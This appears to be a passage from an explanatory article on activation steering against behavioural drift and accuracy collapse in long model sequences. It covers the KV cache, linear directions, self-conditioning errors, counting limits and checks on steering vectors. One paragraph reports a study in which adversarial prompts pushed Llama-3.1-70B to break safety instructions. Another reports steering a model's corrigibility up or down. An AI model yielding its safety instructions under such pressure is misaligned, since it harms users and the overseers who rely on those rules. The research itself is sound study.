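# Steering a language model against drift during long sequences

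## What happens inside a model as a sequence grows

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs by altering the intermediate numbers that the model computes from its input. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, as they are. Steering might help with two problems in long sequences. As a conversation or task grows, a model's behaviour can change even though its weights do not, which is called behavioural drift. On some tasks, accuracy also falls sharply once the sequence passes a certain length, called the degradation threshold. To judge whether steering could help with either problem, one needs a rough idea of what the intermediate numbers are and how they carry over from one word to the next.

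### From input text to the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis from Tübingen, describes how a model generates a token in five steps. First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one an ID. "Cat" might become 1777. Second, a lookup table turns each ID into a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and the model adds information about the token's position. Third, the vector passes through a stack of layers that mix in context from the other tokens. Fourth, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Fifth, a sampling rule picks one, such as 1998 for "sleeps". The program then adds that token to the input and repeats the process, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand repetitions.

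Steering happens in the middle step. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind these models, has an attention part and an MLP. Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. For each token, it consists of the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream does no processing of its own, so a vector that a layer or a researcher adds to it stays there unless a later layer removes it.

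From here on, "activation" means the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, and each of its residual-stream activations holds 2,560 numbers.

The MLP works on each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's activation, the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, by a dot product scaled by the square root of the vectors' length. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

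output = a₁·value₁ + a₂·value₂ + … + aₜ·valueₜ

If three tokens receive weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is mostly the first token's value, with a little of the other two. The model projects that result and adds it to the current token's residual stream. Each layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own weights. A token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

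### The KV cache

A language model stores the keys and values of the tokens processed so far in a KV cache, so that each new token can attend to them without a fresh pass over the whole sequence (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, 2025). It doesn't need to store old queries, because the attention output for a new token depends on all the keys and values but only on that token's own query (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026).

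The key-value cache grows with the text. The model first fills it with entries for the prompt, then adds one key and one value per head and layer for each token it generates. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B's cache takes up 136 KB per token and grew past 100 MB in a 20-turn conversation.

The key-value cache takes a lot of memory, but in an ordinary run it holds no information beyond what is in the tokens. Keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, which is itself a fixed function of the tokens. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with and without the cache, always taking the most probable token, and got identical text. The test was short, but the result follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly shows that rounding errors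 did not change the text.

### Two routes from the past to the present

Earlier steps in a sequence affect later ones through both the text already written and the cached keys and values, which the model computes from its activations. In an unmodified model the distinction hardly matters, because the text determines the cache. Steering changes the activations and therefore the keys and values, so the same text can have a different cache.

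Suppose someone adds a vector to the activation at layer 15 while the model processes token 400. Belitsky and colleagues describe the change as spreading "vertically", through the later layers of the same token, and "horizontally", into future tokens. The horizontal spread happens through the cache, where token 400 now has altered keys and values from layer 16 upward. Every later token that attends to token 400 picks up some of the alteration, even if the text stays the same.

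Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, isolated this route in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They added a steering vector for a concept such as "death" or "programming" to the model's middle layers while it built the cache for a fixed first exchange with a user. They then removed the vector and asked, in a second fixed message, whether anyone had injected a concept. The wording was the same with and without injection, so the model could not detect the injection from the text. Under a prompt that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose from about 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of equal size produced almost no shift.

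The size of the effect depended heavily on the prompt. Without the explanatory document, the figures were 0.2% and 0.3%. Answers to some control questions that people often get wrong also shifted, by up to 25.8 points, so the "yes" alone is weak evidence of introspection. When asked to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, the model got "programming" right almost every time and never got "cats" right. Across all nine, its answers carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about the concept, so fairly specific content had survived in the cache after the steering stopped. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) accepts this but doubts that the model recognises what happened to it.

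A steered cache can also hold states that no text would have produced. Pustovit (2026) makes this claim in *Knowledge Packs* about caches whose stored values he edited directly. He gives little argument for it, but it is hard to see how it could be false in general, because there are far more possible edits than texts of a given length. On 15 coding tasks, his edits raised Qwen3-8B's score for defensive programming from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9. Putting the guidance into the prompt as text raised it to 3.67, so text was more effective than the edits, at least in this small test.

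Steering affects the text only indirectly. It can shift the probabilities for the next token, but the text changes only if the shift is large enough to change which token is chosen. Later changes to the activations can't rewrite a token that is already in the text. A wrong subtotal at token 400 is still wrong at token 4,000, though steering may change how the model uses it.

The effects of steering that persist through the text can also be isolated from those that persist through the cache. If someone steers a model for a long stretch, then discards the cache and has the unsteered model process the transcript afresh, every effect stored only in the cache disappears. The text that the steering caused the model to write remains.

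### Directions and projections

Holding a model's state in place requires specifying a direction along which to measure it. A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space as the activations, and it represents some property, such as "has drifted". The projection of an activation h on v is the number h·v, calculated by multiplying the corresponding entries of h and v and adding the results. It measures how far h lies along v.

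Take activations of two numbers instead of 2,560. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let h = (3, 1). Then

h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

The vector h is the sum of a part along v, 2.6 × v = (1.56, 2.08), and a remainder, (1.44, −1.08), whose projection on v is zero. Adding 2v to h gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises the projection by exactly 2, to 4.6, and leaves the remainder unchanged. If a model's drift shows up as h·v rising gradually from 2.6 towards 4.6 over a long conversation, the obvious remedy is to lower it again.

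Researchers use directions rather than single entries of the vector because the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave the same, so there is no special reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. Researchers usually get a direction by comparing activations from contrasting texts. For example, the beginner's guide *Implementing activation steering* subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" and adds the difference while the model processes a sentence about hating the world.

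### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that properties of interest lie along directions. The weak version holds that a model represents some properties as directions, and the strong version holds that it represents all of them this way.

Braun calls the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists the counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle, which keeps every day next to both of its neighbors, as a straight line can't. Several models place the numbers they use in two-digit addition on a spiral, which probably matters for steering a model through a long count.

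The weak version has plenty of support. Researchers have found usable directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and political leaning, among others. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can reply that any property found not to be linear was not among the "some". They want researchers to specify the model, layer, property and test data for each claim. A model trained on moves of the board game Othello shows why the choice of property matters. Linear classifiers recovered whether a square held a black or a white stone only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers tested whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99%.

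Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a property being decodable, meaning that an outside observer can compute it from the activation, and the model using that representation to produce its output. A classifier can show that a property is decodable, but showing that the model uses it takes an intervention. This distinction is central to steering against drift, because a projection may rise steadily as a model goes wrong without causing the drift. In that case, forcing the projection down will not fix the problem.

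Most work on steering assumes the hypothesis without testing it. That is defensible, since a method can work without a settled theory, but the assumption can fail unnoticed. Models represent many properties in overlapping directions, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction learned from a limited set of contrasting examples may also capture other properties that varied with the intended one.

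The exception most relevant to long sequences is *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to find a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, even when a prompt told the model to answer everything backwards. Then they replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. Answers to general science questions kept their place along the direction, but for questions about the conversation's topic, answers that had projected as factual at the start now projected as non-factual, and vice versa. The model's own accuracy on questions about the topic fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, while its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 95%.

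The swap also appeared when Gemma took part in such a conversation. It was much weaker after plainly fictional stories, and the 4-billion-parameter version of the model showed little of it. In separate tests, steering along a single direction had opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation, though not in every case. Lampinen and colleagues tried only a small number of conversations, chosen to be dramatic, and they did not establish that the factuality direction causes the answers. Still, a direction learned from short prompts may represent something different after twenty turns, and holding a projection steady throughout a conversation works only if the direction keeps its meaning.

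If a model's activations move along a known direction as its output gets worse, steering can hold them in place along that direction. There is some reason to expect this to work better for behaviour than for accuracy. A model's tone or persona might well depend on where its activations sit along one line. But a correct answer at the end of a long task depends on particular information, such as the current total or the name on page three, and fixing the value of one projection doesn't supply that information. For accuracy, steering could at most stop something from interfering with information the model still has.

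## Gradual drift, compounding errors and sudden collapse

Models fail on long sequences in different ways, and steering would need to do something different in each case. A model can make mistakes at a constant low rate until one of them ruins the task. It can make mistakes more and more often because its earlier ones are still in the context. Or it can answer correctly up to a certain length and almost never beyond it. These failures are easy to confuse on a chart of accuracy against length because accuracy falls in all three.

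### Defining drift and thresholds

Behavioural drift can be measured using any behaviour that can be scored, such as following an instruction. If b(n) is the share of replies at turn n that show the behaviour, across many conversations, then drift by turn n is b(n) − b(1). For a model that follows a formatting rule in 98% of first replies and 70% of fortieth replies, drift by turn 40 is −28 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the requests at turn 40 are about as hard as those at turn 1, and long tasks often get harder as they go.

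The definition of a degradation threshold also needs to specify how sharply accuracy must fall. A convenient measure is how much longer the sequence has to get for accuracy to drop from 80% to 20%. If 10% longer is enough, the task has a threshold. If the sequence has to be seven times as long, accuracy declines gradually, and any single "threshold" is an arbitrary cut-off.

It also matters whether length is measured in steps or tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on AI agents, distinguishes long-horizon tasks, which take many steps, from long-context models, which can attend to many tokens at once. Software that summarises as it goes can complete a very long task using a short context, and a model with room for a whole book can still fail on a short list.

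### Independent errors

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It then gets all of t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run of 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the length H at which success drops to a chosen rate s:

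H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a per-step success rate of p = 0.99, the chance of completing the sequence without an error falls to 80% after about 22 steps, 50% after 69 and 20% after 160. Going from 80% to 20% therefore takes a sevenfold increase in length. That ratio is the same for any p, because it equals ln(0.2)/ln(0.8), or about 7.2. A more reliable model only stretches the curve. At p = 0.999, success falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69. So constant, independent errors can't produce a sharp threshold, however reliable the model is.

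The model does not drift in this case, because the hundredth step is as reliable as the first. A method for holding the model's state in place would therefore have no drift to correct. Steering could still help if it made every step more reliable, but that would be an ordinary improvement in accuracy.

Real tasks don't follow the formula closely. Chen and colleagues call it a useful null model (a baseline to test against) and point to cases that depart from it. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens, capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model also had some runs in which it went badly wrong, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear relation to when the context window filled up.

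### Errors that cause further errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task whose steps are trivial and require no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Sinha and colleagues had Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters keep a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. That score fell over successive turns, which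 independent errors can't explain.

Accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it contains mistakes. To tell these apart, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any drop since turn 1 must come from length. Accuracy did drop in the smaller models, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, however, accuracy at turn 100 fell, including in the largest models.

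Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. In their explanation, training rewards a model for predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. They compare it to the personality shifts that other researchers have found in long conversations, with the model here drifting towards a personality that makes errors.

If that is right, self-conditioning is the accuracy problem that looks most like behavioural drift, and there might be a direction for "the writer of this text gets sums wrong". Sinha and colleagues did not look for one. Steering against it could at best make the next update more reliable. It would not correct the total already in the text, so a model that correctly added 12 to a wrong subtotal of 340 would still get a wrong total of 352.

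Some remedies work without changing the activations. The most effective was "thinking", where a model trained by reinforcement learning writes out its reasoning before each answer. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have directed the models toward solving the task instead of continuing the text. They also note that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts fairly fresh. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

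A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, also helped. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy held up for longer with shorter windows. A short window works for a running total because each step needs only the previous total from earlier turns, but it would fail on a task that depends on something from fifty turns ago. Asking models to check their earlier answers helped less. The Gemma models improved in the early turns, but the checking used up the context window and they then collapsed sooner and more steeply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

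It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters outside toy tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They admit that whether a given step was a mistake is a matter of judgement.

A single accuracy figure can also hide which part of a task has failed. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps, with thinking off and its own answers left in the context. At each step the model had to increase a counter by one, process the new record by copying a code and adding two numbers, and flag the record if its code had come up before. He scored these parts separately over 20 runs.

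The counter was correct at all 8,000 steps, and errors in processing the current record stayed rare. Failures to handle repeats correctly rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. Some of this rise came from a change in the task rather than from drift. Repeats from 150 or 300 steps back can only occur late in a run, and the model missed those more often. It missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps back no more often late than early, with 7 of 120 missed before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. Some of the rise also came from a change in the model's behaviour. It wrongly flagged new codes as repeats once in 3,860 chances in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second.

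Serval then put a block of irrelevant text in front of each new record. The counter now failed in all 20 runs, while the error rate for processing the current record did not measurably change. At step 100, the added text accounted for only about 800 tokens on top of about 5,900, so length alone is unlikely to explain the failures. In a follow-up on how the errors persist, Serval altered one of the model's past answers so that the counter was 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number.

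These results differ from those of Sinha and colleagues, whose running total failed within a few turns. Serval attributes the difference to his counter only requiring the model to add 1, which it can do by continuing a pattern, while the running total requires a lookup and a two-digit sum every time. He tested one family of models on one kind of task in French, and the figures here come only from the 8-billion-parameter model, so they probably won't carry over exactly to other settings.

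### Accuracy that collapses at a certain length

The clearest evidence for sharp thresholds comes from counting tasks. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan gave 126 model variants a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained. The test started at a length of 32, drew 16 random lengths within 20% of that, and averaged the size of the model's errors. If the average error was below 5% of the length, the model moved up to longer strings. If not, the test searched between the longest length passed and the shortest length failed. The random lengths stop a model from passing by repeating one plausible guess.

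The ladder gives a quick estimate of where counting fails, but it tolerates small errors and skips most lengths, so it gives little information about how narrow the range is over which accuracy falls. Dai and Fan replaced it in a rewritten version of their paper, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026). They ask for the count once at every length from 1 upwards and mark an answer right only if it is exact. They then find the cutoff length that best divides the results into a part where the model is right more than half the time and a part where it is right less than half the time. If two accuracy rates fit the results clearly better than one, they take the cutoff as the model's counting capacity.

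The first wrong answer would be a poor substitute, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model later got at least one longer string right.

Dai and Fan measured how many items 205 models could count, testing many of them with reasoning both on and off. Every model whose limit the test could measure lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. The median model lost count after 0.045% of its advertised context window. Across the release years covered, context windows grew about 80-fold, while median counting capacity grew 1.6-fold.

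To measure how steeply accuracy falls, they scanned the region around the limit five more times in each of ten models and pooled the results. In the nine models where they could measure the fall, accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% over a median of 26 items, or about a tenth of the model's capacity. Some of the results appear below next to the prediction for independent errors.

| | Last length with at least 80% right | First length with at most 20% right | Growth in length |
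|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 205 | 216 | 1.05× |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 107 | 1.09× |
| Claude Fable 5 | 313 | 345 | 1.10× |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 347 | 391 | 1.13× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 134 | 1.44× |
| Independent errors, 99% per step | 22 | 160 | 7.2× |

The widest fall of the nine, in GPT-5.6 Sol, was still much narrower than a sevenfold stretch. Dai and Fan warn against calling the collapse a true step, because their fit assumes two flat levels and doesn't estimate how fast accuracy changes between them. But they also averaged accuracy over neighbouring lengths, which would spread even a perfect step over about seven items, so the falls of 9 and 11 items in GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are close to the narrowest the method could have shown.

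Exact scoring probably explains part of the sudden drop in scores, since slips of one to five items are common. If a model's count gradually became less precise, it would soon be off by one or two, and a test that accepts only exact answers would show a sharp fall. But a gradual loss of precision doesn't explain the larger errors. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, and many models jump to round numbers.

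The limit also depends on the separator between items. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 with section signs. Across the 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning, turning it on did not change the median capacity, though it used a median of 224 times as many output tokens. Thinking had a different effect on running totals, but in that task a model can write each total next to the word that produced it. When a model counts letters, a note such as "40 so far" is of little use if nothing marks which "a" was the fortieth.

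Sudden failure is less well documented for behaviour. One small exploratory experiment tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 26 long dialogues. In 14, the model was told never to use contractions, and in the other 12, adversarial prompts pushed it to break safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues. In 20 of those, the change was sharp, most often near turn 10, with no gradual slide beforehand. The difference between activations from compliant and non-compliant turns had a similar direction for both kinds of instruction (cosine similarity 0.86, where 1 means the same direction).

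If this held up, steering along one direction might prevent several kinds of failure, but the evidence is thin. The experiment covered one model and didn't test whether changing the activations changed the behaviour. It recorded activations only every five turns, so a slide lasting three or four turns could look like a jump. Scoring replies only on whether they contain a contraction also favours sharp results. Activations at turn 5 gave only a weak early warning. They predicted eventual failure with 71.4% accuracy, which matches 10 of the 14 contraction dialogues, while always predicting failure would have scored 64% because the model broke the rule in 9 of the 14.

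### Looking for gradual change behind a sudden failure

A sudden failure in the output could come from a gradual change inside the model. Some internal quantity could rise slowly for a long time before it changes the next token from right to wrong. If so, one could monitor that quantity and intervene before the output fails.

The Fatigue Index is an attempt at such a warning signal. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, compute it at every generated token from three measurements. One is how much attention the last layer pays to the original prompt. Another is how far the current activation at the top layer has moved from the activation at the end of the prompt. The remaining one is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is very sure of the next token and high when it is not. Each becomes a penalty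 between 0 and 1, and the index is a weighted sum:

index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.25 × distance penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty

If 20% of attention goes to the prompt, the attention penalty is 0.8. With a distance penalty of 0.6 and entropy in the normal band, which adds no penalty, the index is 0.32 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.47.

On three question-answering datasets, the index had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.86 with how repetitive OPT-2.7B's output was. The correlation was only about 0.4 when Marwah and colleagues used just the first 20 tokens, so the index is better at detecting repetition that has already occurred than at predicting it.

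Marwah and colleagues describe the index as a correlational risk indicator, not a direct measure of a mechanism in the model. They chose the weights, and they did not show that any of the three signals causes the decline or test whether acting on the index improves the output. Part of the correlation is built in because repetitive text tends to have low entropy. The attention signal has the largest weight, but on its own it did worse than chance at identifying badly repetitive outputs. The largest models had 13 billion parameters, and the longest outputs were 120 tokens, which is short for "long-horizon" generation.

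The distance term is also a problem for steering because it measures how far the activation has moved but not in which direction. An activation has to move as the text changes, or the model would keep predicting the same token. Marwah and colleagues found that the distance grew at a similar rate in most models and that larger models did not drift less. They suggest that larger models stay coherent while drifting. Pulling the activation back to where it started could therefore remove useful content along with whatever is going wrong. The projection onto a particular direction is a better target if that direction is related to the failure.

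### Delay, prevention and recovery

The claim that steering "helps with long sequences" can mean three different things. Suppose a model starts to fail at around 100 items. Steering could delay the same failure until 150 items, prevent it for as long as the steering runs, or bring the model back to correct answers after it has failed. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

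Showing that steering delays failure requires measuring accuracy at many lengths, with and without steering, and repeating the measurements enough to rule out noise. Dai and Fan found that a single scan can put a model's counting limit 20 to 30% away from the limit found in other scans of the same model, so a steered run that fails at 120 items instead of 100 is weak evidence of a delay by itself. If errors are independent, steering can only delay the decline in accuracy. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% moves the length at which accuracy falls to 80% from 22 steps to about 45, and the length at which it falls to 20% from 160 to about 321, but the curve keeps its shape.

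Showing that steering prevents collapse, rather than delaying it, requires testing the model far beyond the length at which it used to collapse. No finite test can fully rule out a long delay, but if the model still works at ten times that length, prevention is the better description. Another test is to switch the steering off partway through a sequence. If the model then fails, the steering was suppressing the failure. If it continues correctly, its success may depend on the earlier part of the sequence, as self-conditioning would suggest, since a model that has made few mistakes so far has fewer to imitate.

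For recovery, the steering has to stay off until the model has failed. Recovery is the hardest of the three to achieve, because by then the errors are in the text and in the KV cache. The definition of recovery also matters, because a model may go back to updating its total correctly while the total stays wrong.

Serval's experiment with reminders instead of steering shows that preventing errors can be much easier than recovering from them. He again put the irrelevant text before every record, this time for 200 steps, and the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when he also stated the correct count before every record, but in 19 when he replaced that reminder with neutral text of the same length. He then tried a single reminder just after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, 4 recovered and stayed correct to the end. Another 4 recovered for at least five steps and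 then relapsed, 5 never recovered, 1 was right only briefly, and 1 ended too soon to tell.

Serval's reminder is only partly comparable to steering because it contained the right number, which his program worked out independently of the model. A steering vector contains no such number, so it can only restore a count that the model still holds in some form. Part of the count may well survive. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went past its limit, it got the whole count right in only 9 of 56 replies, but it got the last digit right in 49.

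## How a drift direction is learned and checked

Researchers learn a direction for a property such as "has drifted" from examples, usually by one of four methods. Each method produces a vector even when the model has no such property, so researchers need to test the vector before relying on it.

### Difference of means

The most common method averages the activations from examples that show a behaviour, averages those from examples that don't, and subtracts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, give the standard form. For N pairs of texts,

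d = (1/N) × [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + (h₂⁺ − h₂⁻) + … + (h_N⁺ − h_N⁻)]

where h⁺ is the activation for the text with the behaviour and h⁻ the one for the text without it, both from the same layer. Dividing d by its length gives the direction v.

Both texts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with "A" and the other with "B". The activation at the answer letter in one text was subtracted from that in the other. Subtracting cancels out whatever the two texts share, and averaging the differences over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair.

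Take two undrifted activations, (1, 1) and (3, 1), and two drifted ones, (5, 4) and (5, 6). The undrifted mean is (2, 1) and the drifted mean is (5, 5), so

d = (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4)

The difference between the two group averages has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The undrifted activations have projections of 1.4 and 2.6 on v, and the drifted ones have projections of 6.2 and 7.8. The midpoint between the groups' average projections is 4.5, so a new activation with a projection above 4.5 looks drifted.

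### Probes, principal components and optimised vectors

A linear probe learns weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts a property of the text from the activation h. The direction is w divided by its length. Several directions can give high accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one is right. In the example above, one probe could separate the two groups perfectly by checking whether the first number is above 4, and another by checking whether the second is above 2.5. Their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and steering along them would have different effects. With 2,560 numbers per activation and only a few hundred examples, there are far more ways to separate the groups.

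Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations vary most, without using the labels. For the four activations above, it gives (0.6, 0.8) again, because drift is the largest difference among them. In real conversations, the largest difference could easily be the topic. When Panickssery and colleagues applied the method to their multiple-choice data, the activations always separated by answer letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

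The fourth method optimises the vector directly for an outcome. It adds a trial vector to the activations, measures how improbable the wanted output is, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. For a wanted token y, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log p(y | text, with αv added at one layer)

A vector found this way affects the output by construction. But the search scores only the outcome, so it may find a vector that makes the model produce the wanted word without changing the behaviour the word was supposed to indicate.

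### Position and length

All four methods can pick up the wrong property. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that the two sets of examples often differ in unintended ways, such as length, syntax and answer format.

Drift makes this problem worse because drifted examples usually come later in a sequence. Suppose the drifted activations in the example come from turn 40 and the undrifted ones from turn 2. Suppose also that the first number rises by 3 between those turns in every conversation, drifted or not. Undrifted activations at turn 40 would then be (4, 1) and (6, 1), with a mean of (5, 1). Subtracting that from the drifted mean of (5, 5) gives (0, 4), so the direction for drift alone is (0, 1). The original direction, (0.6, 0.8), also includes the effect of position in the conversation.

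Language models represent something closely related to position. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school maths problems, the probe was off by about 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. They also added the probe's direction to the activations at layer 24 throughout the answer. The mean answer length was 227 tokens without steering, and went from 155 to 283 tokens as the steering strength went from −8 to +8.

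The experiment showed control over answer length but did not measure whether the answers were still correct. It also had no random-vector control. The effect depended on the layer, since a strength of +4 at layer 8 made answers shorter instead of longer.

If a drift vector contains some of this length direction, steering with it could appear to reduce errors when it only shortens the output. A model that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to make a mistake, even if no step has become more reliable.

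The remedy is to compare drifted and undrifted runs at the same position. For example, one can run the same conversation many times and, at turn 40, subtract the mean activation of the runs that stayed on track from that of the runs that drifted. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) similarly compares answers that derail with answers that don't, taking every activation at the start of the answer. Sinha and colleagues' artificial histories would also work, since two histories can have the same length and differ only in their share of errors.

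Merzouk and colleagues tested whether a probe's prediction of the remaining length jumps when a model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. For each of 55 such moments in Qwen3-4B's answers, they picked 100 ordinary tokens from other answers at about the same position, where the probe had been about equally accurate. The prediction rose by 73 tokens on average at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at the ordinary tokens. The matching rules out position as the explanation, but the probe might be reacting to the word itself.

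Runs matched by position can still differ in length. Merzouk and colleagues could partly predict the length of an answer from the last token of the prompt. Two runs at turn 40 can therefore differ in how much the model is about to write, and drifted runs may tend to be longer. It would be sensible to match the final length as well, or at least to check how similar the drift direction is to the length direction.

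Another option is to pair each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples before subtracting, as *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does. Similar activations often come from similar words, so the subtraction should leave mostly the difference in context. For drift, position is part of the context, so both activations in a pair would still need to come from the same point in the sequence.

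### Decoding a property and controlling it

A direction that predicts a model's wrong answers may not contribute to them. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B that was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the probability of the target word.

Billa's explanation is that steering works when the direction lines up with the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for each token. He applied that step to activations from earlier layers and measured how often the correct answer scored highest. Across 24 concepts, the highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Part of that correlation comes from concepts that had rates near zero and could not be steered at all. Without them, it was only about 0.5 in two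 of the smaller models. Billa tested only single-token answers, and drift usually shows up over many tokens, so we can't yet use this rate to predict whether a drift direction will work.

Successful steering doesn't prove that the unmodified model uses the direction. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that although pushing activations along their length direction changes the output's length, an unsteered model might determine when to stop in some other way. Testing this would require removing the natural variation along the direction and checking whether the model loses control of its output length. For drift, it would also help to raise the activations' projection onto the drift direction in a fresh conversation and check whether the model begins to drift.

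### Held-out data, random vectors and both signs

A vector should be tested on examples that were not used to make it. For drift, this means holding out whole conversations, because neighbouring turns of one conversation are too similar to count as separate tests. Holding out an entire kind of task also helps. Merzouk and colleagues found that length probes trained on counting tasks did not beat a constant guess on ordinary text in any of 22 comparisons, while probes trained on ordinary text beat a constant guess on counting tasks in 10 of 18. A drift direction learned from a toy task may similarly fail in conversation.

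The random-vector control repeats the experiment with random vectors of the same length as the learned one. Adding any large enough vector can disturb a model, so the learned vector has to have an effect that random ones don't. Several random vectors are better than one, since a single one may happen to help or hurt.

Testing a vector by both adding and subtracting it helps show whether it controls a behaviour or just damages the model. If adding the vector increases a behaviour, subtracting the vector should reduce that behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on 50 held-out questions per behaviour, measuring the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching the behaviour. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people correct or change the model, the probability was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For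 sycophancy, it was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. With so few questions, the drop of 0.03 when the vector was added may be noise, but adding it did not appear to make the model more sycophantic.

### Changing the answer format

A vector can pass these checks and still control the wrong thing. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given situation. They then changed what the letters stood for and kept the vectors the same. A vector for "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning.

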